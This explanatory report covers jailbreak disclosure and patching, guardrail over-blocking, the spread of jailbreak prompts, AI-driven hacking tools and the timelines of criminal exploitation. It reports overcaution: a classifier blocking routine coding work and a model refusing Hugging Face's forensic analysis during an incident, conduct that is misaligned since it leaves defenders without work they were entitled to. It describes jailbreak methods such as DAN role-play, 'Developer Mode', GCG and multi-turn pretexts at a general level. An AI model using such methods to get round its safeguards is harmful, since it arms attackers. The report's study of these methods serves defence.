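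Developers in the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, with one another, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. How much they use this arrangement is not public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer an independent clearing house that receives reports, grades them, tells every affected company at once and sets a deadline for publication. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has played a similar role for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

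### Patching and publishing

A company that hosts its own model can fix a jailbreak for every user at once. For Fable 5, the controls ended 18 days after the directive. The fix probably took less time, because those 18 days also included the review of Amazon's report and the talks with the government. Anthropic now promises to begin deploying first measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

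It is harder to tell how much the fix covers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the new classifier leaves the model's abilities intact and that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing about techniques nobody has found yet. That is a fair criticism of any patch, but it may be too pessimistic about related attacks, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's figure of over 99% covers the specific technique in the report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks variations.

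Quick patching also requires information about users. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and admits that this policy is a real drawback in its dealings with customers. The company could also use the data to check whether anyone else had used a newly reported method in the previous month.

The ease of patching a hosted model changes the case for publishing its flaws. When a researcher publishes a flaw in ordinary software, millions of people learn that they need to install an update. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so publication doesn't protect them. Publishing before the fix mostly helps attackers, who can copy the method immediately. Publishing afterward helps other developers check their own models and lets outsiders judge whether the company acted promptly, though it still carries some risk if the same method works on a competitor's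 unpatched model.

Open-weight models never reach the safe stage, but publishing a jailbreak for one adds less danger than publishing one for a well-defended commercial model, because people can already remove an open-weight model's refusals.

The content of a disclosure matters as well as its timing. A general description of a weakness lets other experts look for it, but a beginner can't use it without further work, whereas they can simply copy a finished prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

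Some researchers withhold their methods. In July 2026, the independent researcher known as Pliny the Liberator announced a universal jailbreak technique and chose not to release it. Outsiders cannot check the claim because they have not seen the technique. If the technique works, withholding it keeps it from people who could only have copied it, but also from any AI developer that Pliny has not told. The announcement alone may encourage skilled attackers to look for a universal jailbreak, because it gives them some reason to think one exists.

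Keeping a jailbreak secret works only until someone else finds it. Public technique libraries and automated searches make rediscovery more likely, so reporting the jailbreak privately to the developers is usually better where a channel exists. Without one, a frustrated finder may post it on social media for attention or to force a fix. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market.

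### The cost of blocking too much

Users were already complaining about Fable 5's guardrails before the recall, and on June 12 Anthropic cited those complaints as a sign of how strong the guardrails were. The classifier that ended the dispute made the problem worse, because it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. An older model answers these requests instead.

Even an accurate filter blocks mostly innocent requests when attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, one coding request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 malicious ones and about 10,000 innocent ones. This is why a slightly wider safety margin can annoy so many customers.

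Fable 5's classifiers disrupt security professionals more than other programmers, because ordinary security work looks like an attack. The classifiers are supposed to block penetration testing, in which someone breaks into a system with the owner's permission, and even work for bug bounties. Anthropic expects to keep blocking both until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate. The classifiers should let users analyse logs, respond to incidents and take malware apart, but the company accepts that they will sometimes block this work by mistake.

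In July 2026, such a refusal delayed Hugging Face's response to a break-in. The main cloud model used by the company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, refused to analyse the forensic data. Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, reports the incident but doesn't name the model or say how long the delay lasted. The refusal is understandable, since evidence from a break-in can contain the attacker's own commands and code, which a filter for malicious text would detect.

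Talos calls this the "safety penalty", meaning that guardrails slow defenders down while attackers use models that have none. That overstates the contrast, since some attackers use guarded models and have requests refused. The claim also comes from a company that sells security products. But defenders do have less time. An attacker whose request fails can usually try another model the next day, while a company in the middle of a break-in may lose more data every hour.

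The recall also took a tool away from defenders. Amazon's researchers had reported a bypass of Fable 5's guardrails, not of the controls on who could use Mythos 5. But the order covered both models, so partners who used Mythos 5 for defensive work lost access. Some American organisations regained it after two weeks, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about other partners in the US and abroad.

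Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse legitimate work, and to consider sending refused requests to an unrestricted model on their own computers. That would have suited Hugging Face, but it requires hardware and staff that a small company may not have. The alternative is vetted access to a less restricted commercial model, which helps only if the company applied for it before the break-in.

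## Jailbreak prompts shared online, from 2022 to 2026

Most people who share jailbreaks post them on Reddit, the chat platform Discord or prompt-sharing websites without first reporting them to a developer. Anyone can copy the prompts from these sites, and some end up on criminal forums.

### The first year

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of these prompts. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds, shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three websites, and in two public datasets. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

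The 131 "jailbreak communities" the researchers report are clusters of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people. The 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak are a better guide to the number of people, though one person can have several accounts. Nearly four in five of these accounts posted only one jailbreak. Twenty-eight kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the busiest, on Discord, posted 36 over 250 days.

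About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters involved two accounts and lasted 42 days from the first prompt to the last. The 11 larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and adapt the prompts that work, while the others soon disappear. Part of the difference in duration arises because a cluster with more prompts has more chances to include a late one.

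The oldest large cluster grew out of DAN, short for "do anything now", a prompt that tells ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. It first appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. On average, jailbreaks appeared on websites 23 days after they appeared on Reddit or Discord. One cluster took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. That delay may have been deliberate, because Discord users had asked each other to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection.

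The team tested five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters with 390 forbidden questions, asking each question five times. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 gave a forbidden answer 68.5% of the time with a jailbreak and 41.0% of the time without one. The rate without a jailbreak was so high because many of the questions asked for things like legal opinions or political campaign material, which OpenAI's policy restricted but the model usually provided. The jailbreaks made far more difference on questions the model normally refused. For illegal activity, the rate rose from 5.3% without a jailbreak to 51.7% with an average one and 100% with the best. Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them had been online for over 240 days.

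The same prompts worked almost as well on the June version of GPT-3.5, at 67.1%, but their success rate dropped to 10.3% on the November 6 version. That version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came inside one of the blocked prompts, so Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves. But small random changes to a tenth of the words in the best remaining prompt raised its success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

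A defender can keep up with this kind of rewording. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector on jailbreaks from early 2023 and tested it on later ones. Over nine months, the share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When they retrained it every week on its own predictions, without new human labels, it missed about 0.3%. This worked because most new prompts resembled older ones. But the data only approximate real traffic, which companies keep private. Piet and colleagues drew many of the prompts from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and sampled the popular ones more often.

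### What has changed since 2023

The best evidence on criminal forums comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), for which Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched a large archive of forum posts for words related to AI. They first analysed 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, and later extended the sample to 175,290 threads, up to July 2026.

Forum users had some early success with jailbreaks, but from late 2024 many were frustrated because working methods had become hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. They turned to sharing well-established jailbreaks for open-weight models, which they could run offline and no developer could patch. These models were slower and less capable, and they needed expensive hardware. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails are making it harder for beginners to use AI for cybercrime on a large scale, even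 where a determined person can get around them. Open-weight models have improved since, and an old public jailbreak still worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026.

In the first half of 2026, jailbreaks on the forums became more elaborate. One user described a method that combined two companies' models in the same coding agent. The security company Bitsight found a similar change in research covering July 2025 to July 2026, published in September 2026. Stevens reports in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that users were building repeatable workflows that disguise a request, try it on several models and retry after a refusal. They were also more interested in AI agents, which may be able to read files and run commands, while a jailbroken chatbot can only give advice.

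Old prompts were still around too. Bitsight found a post on a forum called DarkForums, active since 2023, that advertised a free ChatGPT jailbreak. The post's age doesn't show that the prompt still works, and the results from November 2023 suggest it probably doesn't, at least without changes. Stevens describes much of the early material as unverified and says it often failed.

Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* also lists private prompts among the things criminals want. If the best prompts now circulate privately, jailbreaks will look scarcer on public forums than they really are. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see into closed groups. Bitsight's research includes direct messages, but its published summaries contain no counts, so it is unclear whether the new workflows are common or the work of a few enthusiasts.

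### Why posts are a poor measure of use

Other security companies do publish counts, and these are rising. KELA found 52% more discussion of jailbreaks on cybercrime forums in 2024 than in 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Mentions of Malicious AI Tools Spike 200%*. Kishon (2025) adds in *AI Jailbreaking Interest Surged 50% in 2024* that KELA saw criminals constantly sharing new techniques. Group-IB found almost as many jailbreak posts in the first nine months of 2025 as in all of 2024, which implies a monthly rate about a third higher. Most of the posts were about ChatGPT and OpenAI's models.

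Hughes and colleagues give these percentages without the number of jailbreak posts behind them. They sorted threads into topics by computer, and none of the 11 AI-related topics, including the one on jailbreaks, had more than 100 threads in any month. The true numbers are higher because their method left many threads unsorted, but a 52% increase may still have started from a small base.

Many posts are also advertisements, requests for free access, or speculation about the news. Hughes and colleagues found very little discussion of whether jailbroken models had proved useful, and no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with them. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of the dark-web forum Dread, found a similar gap between talk and action. It divides fraud into six stages, and the two called execution and extraction accounted for only 8 of the more than 1,000 AI-related events.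 AI first came up in those stages 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release, although people discussing techniques had mentioned it even before the release. Criminals may be less willing to describe a fraud they have committed than a tool they would like to have.

An increase in posts can be a sign of stronger guardrails. Forum members need only two new jailbreaks a year if each works for six months, but they need 52 if each works for a week, and they will post many more requests and complaints in between. A decrease in posts can also mean that methods are working. Threads about using AI to mass-produce web articles became less common over time, and Hughes and colleagues think people may no longer have needed to ask because the methods worked.

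Counts of posts also miss people who use jailbreaks without discussing them. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed more than 160 forum conversations. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that many of the products on offer were mainstream models paired with a jailbreak prompt. Customers of these services may never see the prompt. Other criminals don't need a jailbreak because they mostly want help with ordinary programming.

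### Four dates for measuring adoption lag

Four dates would show more clearly how a method reaches criminals: when someone publishes it, when it first appears on a criminal forum, when a criminal is first confirmed to have used it, and when the developer patches it. The adoption lag is the time from publication to the first confirmed criminal use. If the patch comes before that use, publication probably did little harm on that model. Otherwise, the time from first use to patch shows how long criminals could exploit the method.

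Suppose a prompt appears on Reddit on day 0 and on a criminal forum on day 5, and a fraudster tries it on day 9. If the developer blocks the prompt with a patch on day 7, the fraudster is too late. With an open-weight model there is no patch, so the fraudster can still use the prompt on day 9 and for as long as the model is worth using.

The table shows how many of these dates are known for DAN, "Developer Mode" and GCG. DAN and "Developer Mode" are popular prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection. "Developer Mode" tells the model that it is running in a special mode without restrictions. GCG is an automated attack by academic researchers.

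| Method | Published | First post on a criminal forum | First confirmed criminal use | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | By January 8, 2023 | Not known | Not known | Between June 13 and November 6, 2023, for most versions |
| Developer Mode | By February 8, 2023 | Not known | Not known | Between June 13 and November 6, 2023, for most versions |
| GCG | July 2023 | Not known | Not known | Not known |

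The patch dates mark the range between two versions of GPT-3.5 that Shen and colleagues tested, and OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT itself at another time. The average delay of 23 days between a prompt appearing on Reddit or Discord and on prompt-sharing websites shows how fast hobbyists share prompts, not how fast criminals adopt them.

In January 2025, Google reported that a state-backed group of hackers had entered several public jailbreak prompts into its Gemini model to get code for an attack that floods a website with traffic (Fortune, 2025). The attempts failed, and Google had seen only a "handful" of such low-effort experiments, according to Computer Weekly. This is the nearest thing to a dated case, but neither account identifies the prompts, so the lag between their publication and the group's use of them can't be calculated.

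Even with better records, the lag would be hard to interpret. The first confirmed use may come long after the first actual use. An average lag would include only methods that criminals adopted, so it would make adoption look faster and more certain than it is. Copying is also hard to show, since two people can easily think of the same pretext.

Developers could solve part of this problem by searching their logs for the exact wording of a published prompt and for close variants. A match soon after publication would be good evidence of copying. Developers would then have to check what the user wanted, because hobbyists and researchers paste in the same text.

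### Which kinds of research get copied

GCG requires access to a model's parameters. A program calculates which changes to a string of text would make the model more likely to comply, applies the most promising ones and repeats this many times. The result usually looks like gibberish. Piet and colleagues left GCG and a similar method, AutoDAN, out of their dataset because such attacks are less common, expensive to run and require a lot of expertise.

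Hughes and colleagues found no notable discussion of complex adversarial prompting in their threads up to the end of 2025. They argue that laboratory jailbreaks are a poor guide to what criminals will do, and compare them to Rowhammer, a sophisticated attack on computer memory that researchers know well but criminals rarely use. This is good evidence that heavily automated attacks had not become popular on open forums, but it can't rule out that some criminals have used them.

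The difficulty of inventing an attack doesn't fully explain the difference. Once someone has computed a GCG string, anyone can paste it. Removing a model's refusals also requires access to its parameters and some technical skill, yet altered models have reached criminal forums as ready-made downloads. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that together mentioned 61 uncensored models. Most of the 32 promoted finished applications, and in the rest, skilled users explained how to build one locally. These listings are only about one in 500, but they show how difficult methods can reach people who don't understand them.

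Criminals seem most likely to adopt research that somebody has turned into a finished prompt or file, especially if it keeps working. An altered model is probably more attractive to them than a computed string because it lasts. A plain-language role-play prompt is easy to copy but soon stops working on a well-defended commercial model.

Simpler versions of research methods do appear online. The workflows that Bitsight describes use retries and several models, much like the automated searches that researchers run, but the workflows don't need access to a model's parameters. In late 2025, a forum user advised others to approach a forbidden subject gradually and called this "just social engineering". Researchers study the same technique under the name "multi-turn attack". The user may have learned it from research, but could also have thought of it from ordinary experience of persuading people.

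### Whether publication arms criminals

State-backed hackers tried public jailbreak prompts on Gemini, which is direct evidence that some attackers copy what they find. The steady demand for working jailbreaks on criminal forums suggests that many members can't or won't write their own.

Members of the public shared jailbreaks before academics studied them, and researchers have since drawn on their ideas. DAN, for example, came from Reddit. For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), researchers analysed existing jailbreaks, observed how 92 people with varied expertise wrote new ones, and used what they learned to build a program that generates them. Shen and colleagues note that automated attacks often start from prompts already shared online.

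People can also try many plain-language attacks in an afternoon without any special computing. In an organised exercise described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), 48 master's students of AI and robotics each had two hours to attack a small Italian model. They produced 1,364 adversarial conversations, about 28 each. That total includes failed attempts, and some of the students had probably read about jailbreaks.

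Attackers often rely on equally simple pretexts. Google reported in November 2025 that some had posed as students or researchers, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers who told Gemini to act as a security expert. Attackers can think of such pretexts without reading a research paper, so publishing the general observation that models respond to false pretexts does little to help them.

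Researchers sometimes publish tested prompts too. Shen and colleagues released all 1,405 jailbreaks they had collected and reported that light rewording could make many of the ones OpenAI had blocked work again. Both could help an attacker, but the prompts were already online, and the team had informed several of the affected companies. Piet and colleagues later used the collection to build a better detector. In this case, publishing probably helped defenders more than attackers.

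## Security tools and published exploits taken up by attackers

Besides jailbreaks, security researchers and professionals publish programs that carry out attacks and exploits (code that takes advantage of a particular software flaw). They do this so that companies can test their own systems, but criminals can download the same files. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating break-ins, became a standard criminal tool this way. Since 2025, some new tools have used an AI model to run the older ones, so a user can give orders in ordinary language without learning each program. A beginner with such a tool might not need hacking skills or a jailbreak of their own, so it is important to know how soon attackers start using these tools.

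### HexStrike-AI and the Citrix flaws

HexStrike-AI connects AI agents to more than 150 existing security programs. A user can give it a vague order, such as to attack a certain product, and the software turns it into a sequence of technical steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation*. More than a dozen of its agents specialise in tasks such as bug hunting or exploit development, SC Media reports. The tool appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code, around the start of August 2025. Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* reported that a month later it had more than 1,800 stars (a kind of bookmark) and over 400 forks (copies that other users can alter).

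Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, a product that many companies use to manage traffic into their networks, on August 26, 2025 (ThaiCERT, *Hackers Exploit HexStrike AI to Breach New Vulnerabilities*, 2025). The worst let an outsider run code on the device without logging in. The security company Check Point (2025) found that, within 12 hours, people on underground forums were discussing how to use HexStrike-AI to find and attack vulnerable NetScalers. One person, posting in Russian, claimed to have already succeeded.

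The public evidence of exploitation comes from posts like that one. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* describes the evidence as screenshots in which "alleged" threat actors discuss the tool. People who write such posts may be advertising. In a short summary, Check Point Research says more cautiously that attackers "quickly tried to repurpose" HexStrike-AI.

Daily Security Review went further, writing that attackers had reportedly used the tool for a whole attack, from scanning to keeping control of the device, and that some compromised NetScalers were for sale. The Hacker News (2025) describes the machines on offer only as "seemingly vulnerable", and a seller could identify such machines by scanning, without breaking into any of them.

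Even proof of a break-in would not have shown how much HexStrike-AI contributed. SC Media calls the worst Citrix flaw a zero-day, which usually means attackers were exploiting it before a fix existed, so some of them had a working attack before anyone on the forums suggested using AI.

The 12-hour figure measures the time from Citrix's announcement to the first talk of attacking NetScaler with HexStrike-AI. The tool had by then been public for three or four weeks, so the figure doesn't show how quickly criminals adopted it. The time from the tool's release to its first confirmed criminal use is unknown. The time it saves an attacker is also unknown. Check Point Research says it cuts exploitation from days to minutes, but forum posts can't establish that.

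### What Villager's downloads count

Cyberspike, a Chinese group, released Villager at almost the same time, on July 23, 2025, through the Python Package Index, the main public library of add-ons for Python. *Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025) describes how the tool works. The user states a goal, and a DeepSeek model divides it into subtasks and orders them. When a subtask needs hacking tools, Villager starts a temporary copy of Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hundreds of them. If the subtask fails, the model makes a new plan. Because Villager runs on DeepSeek's models, the guardrails on Claude or GPT have no effect on it.

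Regalado and Rousseau counted 10,030 downloads by September 11, and another article in The Hacker News (2025) put the number at nearly 11,000. Neither figure is a count of users, because one person may download a package many times. Automated systems that build and test software also download packages repeatedly, as do mirror sites that copy the entire library, and security researchers download a tool once it is in the news.

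A large part of the total also seems to have come in a short burst. The 10,030 downloads over 50 days average about 200 a day, but Regalado and Rousseau saw only a little over 200 every three days during their investigation. At that rate, the total would have been about 3,300. Most of the rest may have come from mirrors and scanners, which pick up any new package, or from a wave of curious people, but the counts don't distinguish between them.

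The claim that attackers were using Villager is weaker still. Regalado and Rousseau say they discovered it "in active use on VirusTotal", a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check. An upload shows only that somebody had a copy, and that person could have been an attacker testing whether antivirus software would detect it, a defender, or another researcher. Regalado and Rousseau name no victims, and elsewhere in the article they call criminal adoption a "realistic risk", which fits their evidence better. They work for Straiker, a company that sells protection for AI agents.

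There are good reasons to doubt that Villager is simply a tool for defenders. Cyberspike's earlier product, from 2023, contained AsyncRAT, a well-known program for secretly controlling other people's computers. Its functions included recording keystrokes, hijacking webcams and taking over Discord accounts, which few companies would ask a hired tester to do. Villager's temporary copies of Kali Linux also erase their activity logs after 24 hours, although a tester normally needs records to show the client. If Cyberspike intended Villager for attackers from the start, criminals who use it are not repurposing a defensive tool.

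### Hephaestus, a private toolkit

For the Hephaestus toolkit, by contrast, analysts found signs of real break-ins but don't describe any public release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* credits the main analysis to Oasis Security. Cisco Talos discusses the toolkit in its August 2026 study of files that attackers left behind, most of them logs of conversations with AI models.

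Hephaestus divides a campaign among more than a dozen AI agents with fixed roles, including a scout, a hunter, a navigator and a strike agent. Other agents specialise in cloud systems or in the software that companies use to build and release their products. Fifteen playbooks each cover one stage of a campaign. The toolkit gathers information about victims from paid services that collect leaked data, scan the internet or track threats. It can then move from this research to breaking in and keeping access without a human operator.

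Talos found that the operators ran several campaigns over months and broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia. Talos calls Hephaestus a red-team toolkit, so a client may have agreed to some of the attacks, but it also calls the targets victims. The break-ins are much better evidence of use than a forum post, but the adoption lag is unknown without a publication date.

Talos expects private packages like this one to multiply, since AI can write them and then improve them using the logs of earlier runs. If that is right, keeping tools such as HexStrike-AI off GitHub would do little to stop capable groups, which can build their own, though it could still hold back beginners.

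AI can automate attacks on this scale using existing methods. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, an investigation published by the security company Hunt.io, describes a similar system called SecFlow. It turned short objectives into tasks for specialised agents and passed results from earlier tasks to later ones. The break-ins still relied on ordinary scripts, leaked passwords and attack code that other people had published.

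### From published research to stolen passwords

One operator in the Talos study used an AI assistant to turn published material about a software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and access keys. Talos thinks the operator was probably a French speaker. The flaw, React2Shell, became public in December 2025 and lets an outsider run commands on a vulnerable server. It affects React Server Components, software that many websites use to build pages on the server. Researchers had published explanations of the flaw and proof-of-concept code, which usually does little more than show that an attack works.

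AI shortened the work of turning the flaw into a usable tool. It brought together the public research and expanded the demonstration code into two programs. One was a fast scanner that looked for servers that were probably vulnerable, and the other, which was much longer, tried to break into them and collect anything secret. The operator also wanted to use stolen keys for 13 services that store source code, each with its own way of logging in. Standing instructions required the assistant to send out at least three to five research agents before it wrote code for any of these services. Writing code for all 13 is tedious even for a good programmer, and Talos rates the operator's skill as novice to intermediate.

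The code mislabeled some vulnerabilities, was repetitive and used brittle checks to decide whether a server was vulnerable. Some features did not work as described. Talos saw no sign that the operator had discovered anything new about the flaw. But missing a vulnerable server, which would be a failure for a tester hired to check it, matters less to an attacker who will take any server, because there are always more addresses to try.

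The operator was better at the parts that needed less programming. Talos rates them as intermediate at running an intrusion, which included assembling huge target lists, managing powerful servers and organizing the stolen data. The whole scanning project had started from a list of 90 million web addresses. The operator had some experience but lacked one skill, programming, so the case shows less about complete beginners than it might seem to.

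The list of hosts for the React2Shell attack had 9,180 entries, and file names point to data from 54 targets, or 0.6%. Many of the hosts may never have had the flaw, so this figure is not the exploit's success rate. The operator's notes also record 138 working configurations for sending email and 239 keys for two bulk-email services. Some of these may be unrelated to React2Shell, because another part of the project gathered passwords that websites had exposed by mistake.

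Talos doesn't date the operator's first successful theft. The lag between the flaw's disclosure and that theft could be anything from hours to about eight months, when the Talos study was done. Talos also didn't recover any conversation with the AI assistant, so we can't tell whether the assistant ever refused. Criminals were automating published exploits long before language models existed, and nobody knows how long this operator would have needed without the assistant's help.

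### PHP2Shell

The dates for PHP2Shell are much better documented. PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws, more than a decade old, in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites. According to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs stayed in the code because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to develop working exploits and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. AI may have ended the delay of about two years between finding the bugs and showing that they were dangerous. Developers have presumably set aside other old bugs because nobody could exploit them.

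The Foundation released emergency fixes on October 21, but word had leaked before then (Irei, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). Attempts to exploit the flaws began on October 17 (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026). GreyNoise, which runs decoy servers to record attacks, saw its first related scan on the morning of the release. The scanning software identified itself as "php2shell-scan", followed by the number of one of the flaws (GreyNoise, *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). That flaw's entry in the public catalogue appeared five hours later. Whoever sent the scan knew about the flaw in advance, but could have been a researcher checking how many servers were exposed.

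Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell multiplied within minutes of the announcement. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by the next day, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Banks and airlines in Japan took services offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

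Successful attacks were much slower to appear. On October 22, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had not seen any. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cybersecurity agency BSI, said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster, and that the flaws seemed harder to exploit than anyone had thought. But researchers at the startup Tolmo had built an exploit in less than a day, which showed that a skilled team could do it.

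SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation on October 26, five days after the fixes. The Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, but only 171 of those addresses had sent attack code rather than only probing. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had set up to be easy to exploit. No company had reported mass exploitation, and Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, had withdrawn a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency.

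The delay was partly due to how hard the flaws were to exploit. An exploit that works on one server may fail on another with different settings, so attackers could not copy one program and run it everywhere. The security company Trail of Bits had apparently overcome this. Its chief executive, Dan Guido, described an exploit that worked on standard configurations under normal load, but the company did not release it. If it had, the people behind the hundreds of addresses used only for probing might have had a working exploit. Quick patching and the shutdowns must have helped too, but there is no way to separate their effect from the rest.

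Delayed reporting was also part of the reason no victims were known on October 26. Three days later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) described findings by the security company Dream, which said a Chinese attacker had broken into 24 firewalls, mostly on October 23 and 24. The attacker had started with about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet and narrowed them to 240 in four countries. The attacker used an exploit custom-made for that firewall product and combined it with a second flaw, in Linux, to get full control. On 22 of the firewalls, the attacker only left a way to get back in later. The attacker paid much more attention to the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

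Dream found traces of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but it is unclear what the attacker used them for. The American cybersecurity agency CISA declined to comment on the report, and the firewall's maker has not been named. If Dream is right, a capable attacker needed only two or three days to go from the announcement to real break-ins, while most other attackers were still scanning. GreyNoise's decoys recorded their first successful attack on October 28, after more than 200,000 attempts, and had recorded at least six by the time Greig wrote.

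In December, Irei was still asking whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". The low number of known victims doesn't settle this by itself, because the alarm is one reason so many people installed the fix. It is clearer that attackers did not manage indiscriminate mass exploitation in the first five days, even though the two flaws were in software that runs most of the web and AI was available to everyone.

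### Twice as many flaws and the same share exploited

Most flaws get far less attention from attackers and defenders than PHP2Shell, an unusually famous pair. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. It attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

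The stable share means that the surge in AI-found flaws has not led to attacks at a higher rate than before. But 1.4% of a doubled total is still twice as many exploited flaws. For example, it would be 700 out of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 out of 100,000. If attackers could only exploit a fixed number of flaws a year, the share should have fallen by half. It didn't, so attackers seem to have kept up with the people who look for flaws, possibly by using AI themselves.

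The percentage doesn't measure how much damage each flaw does. PHP2Shell counts as two exploited flaws whether attackers use it on 24 firewalls or a million websites. The percentage also covers only exploitation that somebody noticed, and the share for 2026 may still rise because attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in November. It doesn't show how long attackers took or whether the successful ones were experts.

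### Hours, months and unknown delays

These are the dates that can be put together for the five cases:

| Case | Publication | First known talk or attempts | First well-supported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HexStrike-AI | Around the beginning of August 2025 | Within 12 hours of the Citrix disclosure of August 26 | Not known |
| Villager | July 23, 2025 | Not known | Not known |
| Hephaestus | No known public release | Not known | During several months of campaigns, dates not known |
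| React2Shell operator | December 2025 (the flaw) | Not known | By August 2026 |
| PHP2Shell | October 21, 2026 | October 17 | October 23–24, if Dream is right; by October 26 on decoys |

Discussion of a flaw and scanning for vulnerable systems begin within hours of its disclosure, and a leak can start both days earlier. Neither takes much effort or requires the ability to exploit the flaw. A working attack on a difficult flaw takes longer, but may take a skilled group only a couple of extra days. Dream's report came out about five days after most of the break-ins it describes, so defenders who wait for news of the first victim before installing a fix are probably too late.

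John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo expects attackers to keep finding new uses for PHP2Shell for many months. PHP runs in many devices besides web servers, and some are so old that their makers no longer update them. Attackers who start late, using a tool someone else has finished, can still find targets among these devices.

The time from release to confirmed criminal use is not known for any of the AI tools themselves. The delay that matters most for beginners, between a skilled attacker's first success and the appearance of a version anyone can run, is also unknown in every case.

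## Criminal services that sell unguarded AI

Beginners who can't write a jailbreak or run a hacking toolkit can buy access to a model whose guardrails have already been bypassed, which takes no more skill to use than ChatGPT. The seller finds a bypass or copies one from a forum, gives someone else's model a new name and chat window, and charges by the month or by the message.

Sellers describe very different products in almost the same words. Some services are wrappers, which pass the customer's requests to a commercial model with hidden text meant to stop it from refusing. Others run an open-weight model with its refusals already removed, so they need a rented computer but no jailbreak. Some sellers offer only cheap access to a commercial model through stolen accounts or abused free credits. Their customers face the same guardrails as everyone else unless the seller adds a jailbreak. Other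 sellers take the money and deliver nothing.

The developer of a commercial model can cripple a wrapper by blocking the jailbreak it relies on or closing its accounts. Developers have no control over altered copies of their open-weight models, but a hosting company can refuse to run them.

### WormGPT and its rivals in 2023

WormGPT was the first of these services to become famous. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, reports that it was released on Hack Forums in June 2023. It ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021, and cost €60 to €100 a month, or about €5,000 for a private copy. On August 8, 2023, the journalist Brian Krebs named the man behind it. WormGPT closed the same day, and its makers blamed the publicity.

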